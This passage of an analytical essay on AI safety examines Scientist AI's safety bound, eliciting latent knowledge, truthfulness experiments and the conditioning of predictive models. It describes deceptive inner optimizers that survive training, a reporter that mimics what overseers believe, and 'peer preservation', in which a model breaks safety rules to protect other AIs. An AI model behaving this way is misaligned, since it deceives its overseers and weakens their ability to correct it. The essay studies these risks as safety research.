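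probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose R_shell is one in a billion (10⁻⁹). If training can multiply the dangerous fraction by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If training can multiply it by 10⁸, the bound is 10%. At 10⁹ or above, the bound is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out.

The bands are needed because training is very good at finding rare networks, such as the tiny fraction of random networks that can forecast the weather or write a proof. The bound therefore compares trained Predictors only with random ones that have the same loss. But random networks with a low loss are so rare that nobody could collect a sample of them and count how many are dangerous.

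The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which a Predictor is unlikely to make. Suppose a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before serious harm follows. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues, who give this example, say that it is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

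The independence assumption is also the weakest part of the illustration. A network uses the same weights for every question, so one fault could produce thousands of matching errors. Suppose one Predictor in a million had a general tendency to underrate gradual psychological harm, and this made it dangerous. R_shell would then be about one in a million, regardless of the number of messages.

An appendix to the paper shows how much depends on this. For a single band, it bounds the fraction of dangerous Predictors by

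exp[K + K_μ + log N − dΨ]

The term dΨ measures how rare each harmful pattern is, and N is the number of these patterns. K_μ measures how far the random starting weights are biased towards danger, while K measures how far information available during training happens to point towards it. With invented values of 20 for K, 5 for K_μ, 30 for log N and 100 for dΨ, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If shared faults cut dΨ to 50, the exponent becomes positive and the bound becomes useless. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dΨ could fall sharply if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary with little effect on loss.

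Researchers cannot compute C_bad or R_shell directly in practice. They could train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that the dangerous fraction is small, but finding none would support that claim only weakly. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a dangerous result is below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million independent training runs with no dangerous results.

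### Could an agent arise without being rewarded?

The most serious challenge to the bound is an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for outputs that serve its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive agent is an example. Consequence invariance does not exclude it, because training would keep it for predicting well without ever rewarding its goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies regardless of where the errors come from. To cause the harm, an inner optimizer must still get many safety-critical answers wrong in a coordinated way, and Predictors that do this should be rare at every level of loss. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder, and that training on a fixed dataset gives it no benefit from influencing future data. An auditor may notice the inner optimizer if it affects the reasoning that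 the Explainer writes out, and if it does not, its false answers should raise the loss.

These replies are weaker than they may seem. An inner optimizer can easily produce coordinated errors, because one goal can generate all of them. The increase in loss could also be tiny. Bengio and colleagues require training to give some minimum total weight to safety questions, but 10,000 wrong answers among trillions of possible questions would barely change the average loss.

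C_bad has a related weakness. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could favour dangerous Predictors indirectly, through features such as capability or fit to the data. If internal planning makes a network better at predicting, and networks that plan are more often dangerous, then training can select dangerous networks simply because they predict better. Experiments are needed to establish whether this effect is small. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing networks with similar losses to see whether signals available during training, such as gradients, can identify networks that stand in for dangerous ones.

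The paper also gives a simpler result that depends on neither factor, so it does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches P_n, and the trained system becomes safe, assuming P_n is itself safe behind the guardrail. The paper does not establish that assumption, and real training never quite reaches the limit the result describes.

The formal paper is only a few months old, and outside scrutiny is at an early stage. *AI Safety* (September 2026) supports consequence-invariant training and recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. Combining controls would be sensible even if the bound were correct, because nobody knows the values that go into it.

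### Does ordinary pretraining already qualify?

Plain pretraining on a fixed corpus appears to satisfy the plain-language rule. The next token is already in the corpus, so the model's prediction cannot change the text that determines its loss. If developers also choose checkpoints by loss on a fixed set of unseen documents, the consequences of deployment affect neither training nor checkpoint selection. Pretraining also meets the mathematical condition on the loss, because a consequence shuffle does not change past text. It is unclear whether the network's updates meet the stricter condition, but this is also unclear for Scientist AI.

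Consequence invariance therefore separates Scientist AI much more clearly from assistants trained on human approval than from pretrained language models. Scientist AI differs more from a pretrained model in its training target. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument requires that the Predictor with zero loss be safe behind its guardrail. A language model with the lowest possible loss reproduces whatever its corpus contains, including manipulation and threats where a human author would probably have written them. *AI Safety* suggests that such imitation could explain "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. A model could learn this behaviour from a fixed corpus even if its developers followed every rule in the table above.

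## Asking what is true rather than what people would write

Even a language model with the lowest possible loss produces only what people would probably write, and people often write false things. The network may contain better information than its output shows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get that information out. Their thought experiment about the diamond and the security camera explains why this is hard even for a predictor that never makes a mistake.

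### The diamond and the camera

In the full version, an AI guards the diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate how good the forecast footage looks, a model learns to predict their ratings, and a search program picks the actions with the highest predicted ratings. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe.

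A search for good footage makes this worse than an ordinary blind spot, because it will tend to find ways to fool the camera if that is easier than protecting the diamond. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

But the predictor can only forecast normal footage after a theft if it infers that the thief will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, an extra output on the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in the hard ones.

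Two different reporters would get every simple case right. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator answers "no" while the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel even a few of the simple cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

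The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposed remedy of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. If the footage is identical whether the diamond is safe or stolen, a human simulator has to give the same answers in both cases. But developers who cannot see the theft would still have to work out whether a difference in answers came from the diamond or from something irrelevant.

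Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they cannot reward correct answers about it. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that simulates whoever gives the feedback, though the theorem does not show that this outcome is likely. According to Friedl and colleagues, the theorem applies to Scientist AI as well as to agents.

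### What a user can ask

Hubinger and colleagues try to do without the latent knowledge. They agree that anyone who used a predictor to choose actions directly, as in the vault, would probably need that knowledge, so they look for other uses for predictors. Their method relies on observation conditionals, and what someone saw or wrote can reveal a good deal about the world. For example, if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

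A well-chosen observation can therefore serve as a proxy for a fact. To ask about the diamond, a user could write the opening of a report by a jeweller who has gone into the vault and tested the stone. A screen in front of the camera would not fool the jeweller, so the most likely continuation depends on whether the diamond is there. But if someone had swapped the diamond for a fake good enough to fool every jeweller, no report would reveal the swap, even if the network represented it internally.

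A user can ask the Scientist AI Predictor directly how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, by writing that statement in factual syntax. The user can also condition on a fact, for example by asking how likely the owner is to go bankrupt if the diamond is gone, without describing who discovered the loss.

In principle, Scientist AI can also predict text as a language model does. Bengio and colleagues point out that "this text continues with a given token" is itself a statement that is true or false, so a good enough Predictor could recover the usual next-token probabilities. Using a language model to find the probability that a statement is true is much harder. If a user asks a language model to complete "The claim that the diamond is in the vault is", the result is only the probability that "true" would come next in a document.

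Users can still use factual syntax to ask what people would say. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what, factually, an expert chemist would do to make LSD. The answer would be a forecast of an agent's behaviour. They propose that a public version accept only factual queries and refuse those about agents' behaviour.

### Ninety pages that repeat a claim

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of answer can differ. Of 100 web pages on a subject, 90 assert a popular claim and ten do not. The claim is popular whether or not it is true, so a page has an 85% chance of asserting it if it is true and a 75% chance if it is false. Before any evidence, the claim has a 50% chance of being true. One direct measurement also gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

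A text predictor that continues another page of this kind gives the claim a probability of about 90%, which is a good forecast of what the page will say. The measurement barely affects this probability because few of the writers took the measurement into account.

To find the probability that the claim is true, it is easiest to work with odds and multiply them by the strength of each piece of evidence. Suppose all 90 pages copied one article and the other ten are uninformative. The pages then count as a single assertion:

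1 × (0.85 / 0.75) × (1 / 20) ≈ 0.057

These odds correspond to a probability of about 5%. Now suppose that all 100 authors made up their minds independently. Each page that asserts the claim multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.75, and each page that does not multiplies them by 0.15/0.25:

1 × (0.85 / 0.75)⁹⁰ × (0.15 / 0.25)¹⁰ × (1 / 20) ≈ 24

The probability is now about 96%. The table adds three other cases. In every row the text predictor's answer stays at about 90%.

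| Where the pages came from | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| All 90 assertions copy one article | 5% |
| 50 pages are independent, 45 of which assert the claim, and the other 50 are copies | 52% |
| All 100 pages are independent | 96% |
| All 100 are independent, but authors assert the claim 85% of the time whether or not it is true | 5% |
| All 100 are independent, but authors assert the claim 75% of the time if it is true and 85% if it is false | 0.01% |

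To answer the latent query well, the Predictor therefore needs a correct model of why people say things. If the pages are copies and the Predictor treats them as independent, it returns 96% for a claim that is probably false. That is arguably worse than the text predictor's 90%, because a user would have good reason to read the 96% as a judgment of whether the claim is true. Contextualized records won't always reveal the copying, because many people repeat a claim without saying where they found it.

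### How the Explainer's statements become an answer

Often the Predictor cannot be sure whether the pages are copies. It can treat "the 90 pages copy one article" as another latent statement, z, and average over the two possibilities:

P(y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x) × P(y | x, not z)

If copying has a probability of 80%, the claim has a probability of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 96%, or about 23%.

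A realistic question involves many uncertain statements, and just 30 of them have more than a billion combinations of true and false. Scientist AI therefore averages over a sample of combinations. The Explainer proposes a small set of relevant statements, sometimes with a chain or graph that shows which depend on which. The system then draws a truth value for each statement at random, using the Predictor's probabilities, and the Predictor answers the original question as if those values were correct. The system repeats this several times with different draws and returns the average answer.

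In the example, ten rounds would typically contain eight in which the pages are copies and two in which they are independent, for an average of about 23%. But the split could easily be nine to one, which gives 14%, or seven to three, which gives 33%, so getting a stable answer takes many more rounds.

If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, this average would match its immediate answer and the extra work would be pointless. The method is useful because a network's immediate answer might ignore the possibility of copying. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

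Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer will sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trusted verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison works better for bad arguments, which a verifier can reject, than for missing ones. If the Explainer never suggests that the pages are copies, the answer again depends on the Predictor's quick estimate of how reliable the pages are.

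### Why "x is true" must be among the explanations

LawZero requires the Explainer to include "x is true" among the possible explanations of any record of the form "A said x", as in the earlier example of the manufacturer's praise. Without this rule, a Predictor could learn to forecast such records well from the habits of different speakers, and it would get very little practice with factual syntax outside measurements, program outputs and proofs. With the rule, it has to judge whether x is true as well as what A tends to say.

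Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be useful explanations because a single fact, such as one about a chemical compound, can explain what many people in different places wrote. Facts also constrain each other, whereas accurate records of what people said can contain contradictory claims. They describe the central role of factual explanations as an assumption and recommend testing it.

How much the Predictor learns from a record depends on how much the truth influences what people say. In the 90-page example, whether the claim is true changes how often people assert it by only ten percentage points. If it made no difference, as in the fourth row of the table, a million more pages would give the Predictor no information about the claim. The right output would then depend on the prior and the measurement.

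### Subjects with almost no recorded facts

Factual syntax may not work in subjects with few or no factual records in the training data. Nobody can directly observe a politician's motives, for example, so everything in the training data about them is a communication act. A network that uses factual syntax correctly in chemistry might use it badly in subjects like this.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the rule about "x is true" provides practice in every subject where people make claims. They also expect the structure of language to help, because someone who understands "is true" and understands a sentence about motives can combine the two. Today's language models already combine familiar words in new ways. When a statement's meaning remains uncertain, they want the Predictor to give an uncertain answer or the system to withhold its answer.

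This may be too optimistic, because a network that has misunderstood a question will not necessarily be uncertain about its answer. LawZero also does not plan to start from a pretrained language model, so the Predictor would have to learn the meanings of ordinary words from contextualized data alone. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments must confirm good generalization, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

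### Could "true" come to mean "what experts would say"?

Experts are usually right about their own subject, so "x is true" and "experts would agree that x" explain almost the same records. A Predictor that learned the second meaning would be a simulator of well-informed humans.

After Bengio's talk, an audience member asks which part of the project might prove hardest. Bengio replies that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He has arguments that it should not, but he cannot completely rule it out, and he suggests testing whether the meanings match those of a normal language model. Such a test could reveal strange meanings, but it would be much less useful for detecting a drift from what is true to what people would write, because a normal language model also learned its meanings from what people wrote.

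Bengio and colleagues' main defence is that a statement's meaning has to fit a great deal of evidence at once, because the same words occur in measurements, translations, logical consequences and claims by people who disagree. An odd hidden meaning would conflict with some of this evidence or take more information to describe, and the prior favours short descriptions. This is a good argument against arbitrary meanings, but it is weaker against a meaning like "experts believe this", because expert opinion also stays the same when translated and mostly agrees with logic and measurement.

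The two meanings of "true" give different answers when experts are wrong. Suppose experts were right about 98% of the questions that a later measurement settled. If "true" meant "what experts said at the time", the Predictor would be wrong about the other 2%, and a large dataset with dates would expose the difference. But "what experts would say after seeing the measurement" matches the truth on all of the settled questions. It differs from the truth only on questions that human experts never get right, which are where a superhuman predictor would be most valuable.

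In theory, LawZero's training objective rules out this outcome, because only the exact posterior has zero loss. But developers can only compare the Predictor's answers with the records and with its other answers, which is close to the situation in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. The prior might still favour the right meaning, since it does not come from feedback on behaviour. Nobody can check how well this would work until LawZero chooses a specific loss and prior.

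### Beliefs that cannot be put into words

A network may also contain information that no sentence captures. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". Translating between those two descriptions is fairly easy, but it could be much harder if the network relied on concepts for which people have no words. The Explainer can propose only statements in language, so it might not be able to express those concepts.

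Bengio and colleagues reply that the probabilities of the Explainer's statements feed into the final answer, so an argument that merely looks plausible should lead to inconsistencies, which training penalizes. They acknowledge that a network could still hold beliefs that never reach the Explainer, and that ELK is "not fully resolved". Their case for safety therefore relies on dangerous Predictors being rare rather than on a complete solution to ELK.

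In his talk, Bengio sets a more modest aim for the Predictor, which is to sort statements into true, false and unknown. It may return "unknown" even when the network contains the answer, but with enough data and computation, a confident "true" or "false" should be trustworthy. This would be enough for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the answer is "unknown".

Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio asks about the probability of harm. The statement "The posterior probability of this harm is below 1%" is either true or false, even if the harm itself depends on chance.

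The formal paper defines a failure of caution as an answer much more confident than the posterior. At a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But they assume that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions users ask, which is most of what a sceptic would want them to prove.

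The definition also doesn't cover mistakes in the posterior. In the 90-page example, a posterior that treats copies as independent assigns the claim a probability of 96%. A Predictor that also returns 96% is not overconfident by this definition, even if the claim is false.

### Evidence from existing language models

Researchers have studied for several years how language models repeat false claims that people make. TruthfulQA, a 2021 test, asks questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, so a model can fail by imitating their answers.

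*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests how a model trained on such text might still separate truth from falsehood. The people who wrote the text fall into more and less truthful groups, and the writers in each group share features that a model can learn to recognize. The model can then answer truthfully by taking on the persona of the truthful group.

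The paper offers two findings in support. A classifier that read a model's internal activity could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model generated it. Fine-tuning a model on a set of facts also made it more truthful on subjects that the fine-tuning had not covered. In an artificial setting based on arithmetic, the structure of the training data was crucial to whether a model could infer the truthful persona.

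If this is right, it supports the plan to condition a language model, because it suggests that specifying a truthful author can improve answers on many subjects at once. It is more of a warning for Scientist AI, because what looks like a representation of truth inside a network may partly represent the kind of person who tends to be right, which is close to the "what experts would say" problem.

More recent experiments show how easily the surrounding text can change a model's answer. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to factual questions with and without a statement placed before the question. Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.4% of the time with no added statement and 22.4% of the time after a false one. True statements also lowered the accuracy of every model tested, as did a model's own earlier answer to the question. The models had not lost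 their ability to answer, since their weights were the same in every condition.

The earlier finding that a classifier could tell true statements from false ones using Llama 3 8B's internal representations is consistent with this result. But it involved different questions and a slightly different model, so the two results do not show that Llama-3.1-8B internally represented the right answer each time it gave a wrong one.

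Asking a model directly for a verdict has other problems. In one test from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to label statements as true, false or neither. The table gives the share that Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical model, labelled correctly.

| Subject | True statements | False statements | Statements that are neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 89% | 92% | 42% |
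| Medical indications | 68% | 75% | 20% |
| Word definitions | 73% | 72% | 22% |

On medical indications, its specialty, the model labeled 58% of the "neither" statements false and 21% true. "Neither" is not quite the same as Bengio's "unknown", and these results come from one small model that was not trained the way LawZero proposes. Still, his guardrail works only if the Predictor reliably avoids a confident answer when it should, and this model usually labeled "neither" statements as true or false.

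## Asking for a document nobody has written: what the model infers

To get new research from a pretrained language model, a user has to write the opening of a document that does not exist, such as a review dated five years from now. The model first has to infer what state of the world would have produced those words, a step Hubinger and colleagues call "back inference". It can infer a different world from the one the user intended.

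In their example, the prompt is a report that Hubinger himself has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with information that he grew up in the Bay Area cannot use that explanation. If it has enough information about his life to rule out the other ordinary reasons too, it might infer that an earthquake drove him out, because even a very good predictor cannot foresee earthquakes.

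Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious earthquake this year is 1 in 1,000 and that Hubinger would certainly leave after one. If the poorly informed model gives him a 2% chance of leaving anyway, the news that he has left raises its probability of an earthquake to about 5%. If the well-informed model gives him only a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving anyway, the same news raises its probability to 91%. The better-informed model therefore favors the stranger explanation, and a user who only wanted to know how Hubinger's research would go in another city would mostly get text about the aftermath of a disaster.

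### A page dated 2031

The model also has to infer what kind of text the prompt is. For example, a model's training data might end in 2026 while its prompt is the start of a web page dated 2031. The page might really come from 2031, if data collection continued after 2026. It might also be an older page with the wrong date, fiction, a joke, or something a user typed to get an answer from a model.

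The table gives each explanation an invented weight. By Bayes' rule, an explanation's posterior probability is its share of the total weight. The last two columns add a source tag of the kind described earlier. In one, the tag is 1,000 times more likely on a real page than under any other explanation. In the other, users often copy the tag into their prompts, so it is as likely on a prompt as on a real page.

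| Explanation | Weight | No tag | Trusted tag | Tag that users copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real page from 2031 | 0.001 | 1% | 93% | 5% |
| Older page with the wrong date | 0.01 | 12% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Fiction or a joke | 0.05 | 62% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Prompt typed by a user | 0.02 | 25% | 2% | 95% |

Without a tag, only about one continuation in 100 would be an attempt to forecast a real page from 2031. About 62 would continue a story, and a story set in 2031 can look just like a forecast.

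A user can also condition on more observations. For a textbook that claims to solve AI alignment, Hubinger and colleagues suggest specifying that the post was seen on several days, that it did not appear on 1 April, and that other sources reviewed it in detail. If each observation is ten times as likely for a real page as for a fake one, and they are independent, three of them provide as much evidence as the trusted tag. But they may not be independent, because a novelist who invents a textbook can just as easily invent its reviews. Hubinger and colleagues also mention cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers, which neither a novelist nor the user could forge. The user would have to persuade the researchers to endorse a book that does not exist.

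Even when a prompt passes as a real document, the model writes only what the prompt literally describes. Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote the introduction to a report supposedly presenting a full solution. The longer title made such an introduction more likely, but they could not tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

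### When the prompt looks like a prompt

If the model infers that a user typed the text, the most likely continuation may be more of the user's prompt. Hubinger and colleagues see two ways to avoid this. Developers could try to make prompts indistinguishable from real documents, for example by training a second model to detect fakes and using only the prompts it mistakes for real documents. Or they could accept that the model will recognise prompts, and try to train it to still predict what its camera would show if the document were real.

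"Conditioning Predictive Models" expresses doubt that disguising a prompt as a document from the future will work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, nobody has managed to factor RSA-2048, a very large number, but anyone could check a proposed answer by multiplying. A real document from the future might contain the factors, which a user today cannot supply. The user can leave such details out and let the model fill them in, but a document may look suspicious if it lacks exactly the details that are hard to fake.

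The other approach depends on which camera the model has learned. If the camera covers only the training data, the prompt's weight in the table would fall to zero and a copied tag would work as well as a trusted one. However, real corpora contain collections of prompts, so the model could still infer that the page comes from one. Developers would have to remove such collections or give the model evidence that the page is not from one. Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to solve this problem for commercial reasons anyway, because a model that only extends its users' questions has little use.

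A prompt that contradicts itself or the laws of nature is evidence that the scene takes place in a simulation or a film. A model that sees a video with small violations of physics may infer that it is watching an animation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest avoiding made-up details by conditioning on another program's output. To get a scene with a dog, for example, the user would condition on an image classifier reporting a dog, without supplying a picture.

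The people in the predicted scene might also notice something odd. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions that someone is using his answers to run a company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. His answers after that would be hard to predict. Asking questions that could plausibly come up in a real interview reduces the risk. Developers who impose the condition by fine-tuning could cause this problem by accident, because nobody has written the condition down.

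### Predicting the future or a different present

A user who wants better research than anyone has yet done can ask the model for a document from the future, or for one from a present in which research has gone unusually well. Asking for a future document works only if the model has learned a camera that keeps collecting pages after the training cutoff.

In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that existing models mostly predicted a present-day page with a future date on it. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date. They also asked text-davinci-002, an earlier model in the series, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even if nothing else in the text indicated the year.

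The answers were erratic, though. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a July report of snow in New York and a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when no midterms are held. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They removed an example in which a future date had seemed to improve the output, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. Both models had also been fine-tuned, so the checks provide little evidence about purely pretrained models. They also provide no direct evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

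Asking about the present also has a drawback, because it limits the user to things that could plausibly have happened by now. Suppose a breakthrough has a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing today and a 1 in 5 chance of existing by 2050, and the chance of a convincing hoax is 1 in 1,000 in both cases. A report of the breakthrough dated today would then have only a 9% chance of being genuine, compared with more than 99% for a report dated 2050.

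This favours a future date only if the bad explanations do not become more likely over time, and one of them, that a malign AI wrote the document, probably does. A present date may also lead to less bizarre explanations than the example suggests. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model could explain an early breakthrough by inferring a world in which the whole field is further along. They do not say which date is better.

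### Models that have read nothing recent

Researchers have since trained models only on text from before a chosen date, which lets them compare a model's predictions with what happened next. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models of pre-1918 Polish, lists several other model families, including twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

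Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable they were under the model, in bits per byte. One extra bit means that the text is half as likely. The improbability rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines, each followed by its year.

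| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

TypewriterLM's increase makes a 100-byte description more than 100 billion times less probable. The modern Llama model shows a similar jump after its own cutoff, but there were only 38 events to test it on.

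These results show that a cutoff matters, but not how the models interpret later dates. A model would assign low probability to the events on a page from 1950 whether it treated the page as a real one from an unknown future or as fiction. Some of the increase probably also comes from names and words that did not exist before the cutoff. A more direct test would ask a 1913 model for a newspaper from 1920 and compare the result with real newspapers from 1920 and with fiction about the future written before 1913. Luo and colleagues mention this general kind of forecasting as a direction for later work.

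The date-limited models confirm that a wrong date is a serious explanation for an odd page. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could produce information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to long-running publications catalogued under the year the series began. The text about the Civil Rights Act probably came from a journal of the House of Representatives catalogued under 1789. Talkie has similar leaks, including some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

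Leaks were rare in Luo and colleagues' tests, but the models also recalled little of what they should have. Under strict marking, the better of the two fine-tuned versions of TypewriterLM correctly recalled 6.2% of the events from before 1914 and 0.1% (about one in 1,168) of those from after. A model that recalls more might reveal more leaks from the same corpus.

The style of a prompt is also part of the condition. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the prose of the period, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from about 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from about 66% to 54%. A modern-sounding prompt is an improbable document for a 1913 model, whatever its content.

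### Which year is it for the model?

Hubinger and colleagues treat a document's date as a hidden variable that the model estimates from the text. If they are right, a convincing date in the prompt should change everything that depends on the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by measuring a model's estimate of the current year in two ways.

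One measure uses verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was", but for a year far enough ahead it should prefer "is" or "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones is in effect the year from which the model is writing. Across 13 pretrained models, that year differed from the end of the training data by only about 10 months on average. The other measure is the year a model gives when prompted for it directly, for example with a story that begins "The year is". Pretrained models gave scattered and mostly earlier years, which is reasonable for text predictors, since people set stories in many different years. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, the tested models gave the year in which their data ended.

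The two measures responded differently when van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change the year. Naming a different year in a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of trials across 351 target years, but changed the year implied by grammar in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on data with shifted years brought the grammatical year to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights directly could change either measure, but an edit aimed at the grammatical year left the stated year almost unchanged.

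These models therefore do not seem to have a single estimate of the date that controls the rest of their output. Given a page dated 2031, such a model might state that the year is 2031 and still write about 2028 as if it were in the future. This is a problem for users who rely on date tags, because a tag may change how the document looks without changing the point in time from which the model predicts. The evidence is limited because the models were fairly small and a system prompt differs from a tag used throughout training. Developers who train with tags could repeat the grammar test to check whether their tags work.

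### Assuming a fact or bringing it about

Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because its users can condition on a fact itself. The Predictor no longer has to account for the chance that a document is fictional, misdated or typed in as a prompt. But it still has to infer what made the fact true. Conditioning on the fact that Hubinger has left the Bay Area raises the probability of an earthquake just as much as conditioning on a reliable report that he has left.

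If the user wants to leave the causes of x unchanged, they need an *intervention*, written do(x). In a causal model, an equation determines each variable from its causes and some random noise. Conditioning on x keeps all the equations and discards the cases in which x is false. An intervention replaces the equation for x with "x is true" and keeps the others. Under do(Hubinger leaves), the probability of an earthquake stays at 1 in 1,000, because a researcher's departure does not cause earthquakes.

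The two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80% of patients with a severe case of an illness and 20% of those with a mild case, and half of all patients have severe cases. The drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

| Question | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning: how many of the patients who did or did not take it recovered? | 50% | 68% |
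| Intervention: how many would recover if everyone did or did not take it? | 65% | 50% |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who take it recover less often than those who don't, because more of them are severely ill. An insurer who knows only that a patient took the drug should estimate the chance of recovery by conditioning on that fact, while a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs the chance of recovery under the intervention of giving the drug.

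A guardrail is usually in the doctor's position. Companies tend to run risky commands only after someone has checked them, so the fact that a company ran a command is evidence that it was safe. A guardrail that conditions on the command having been run would therefore underestimate the danger, even though it is supposed to do that check itself.

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to learn interventions, but their formal requirement covers only interventions on the system's own published forecasts. Such an intervention may change the Predictor's probabilities for future events but must not change those for past events. They suggest teaching the format by generating training statements with do() from samples of small causal models. Their framework could in principle handle an intervention such as giving a patient a drug, but the formal language in which they define queries does not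 yet include do(), an extension they leave for later.

Interventions are also harder to learn from data. If the records in the drug example left out how ill each patient was, the recovery rates of 50% and 68% would fit a harmful drug just as well as a helpful one that doctors give to the sickest patients. A Predictor that assigned equal probability to these two causal models would average their predictions and give recovery rates of 57.5% with the drug and 59% without it, from which the doctor would learn almost nothing.

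If a condition contradicts something that the dataset records as true, its posterior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. The exact answer is then undefined, but the network still returns a number. If the condition is merely strange, the exact answer is defined, but the network may get it wrong. Bengio and colleagues' result on caution applies to the mix of questions that users actually ask, and they accept that a trained Predictor may be overconfident on rare ones, which are likely to include strange hypothetical questions.

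Both kinds of system can approximate an intervention by conditioning on a random cause. A user could ask the Scientist AI Predictor about a patient who received the drug because of a coin toss, since the result of the toss doesn't depend on how ill the patient was. The user could prompt a language model with the opening of a report on a randomised trial. The method works best where random assignment is normal. A prompt in which a lottery sends Hubinger to another city would remove the earthquake, but it would also be good evidence that the text is fiction.

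## Checking who the model takes to be speaking: deceptive and misaligned authors

Even when a model treats a prompt as a real document with the right date, it has to infer who wrote the document. A superb game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a chess program by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues use this comparison to explain why asking a language model for better work than people usually produce can lead it to predict an AI author.

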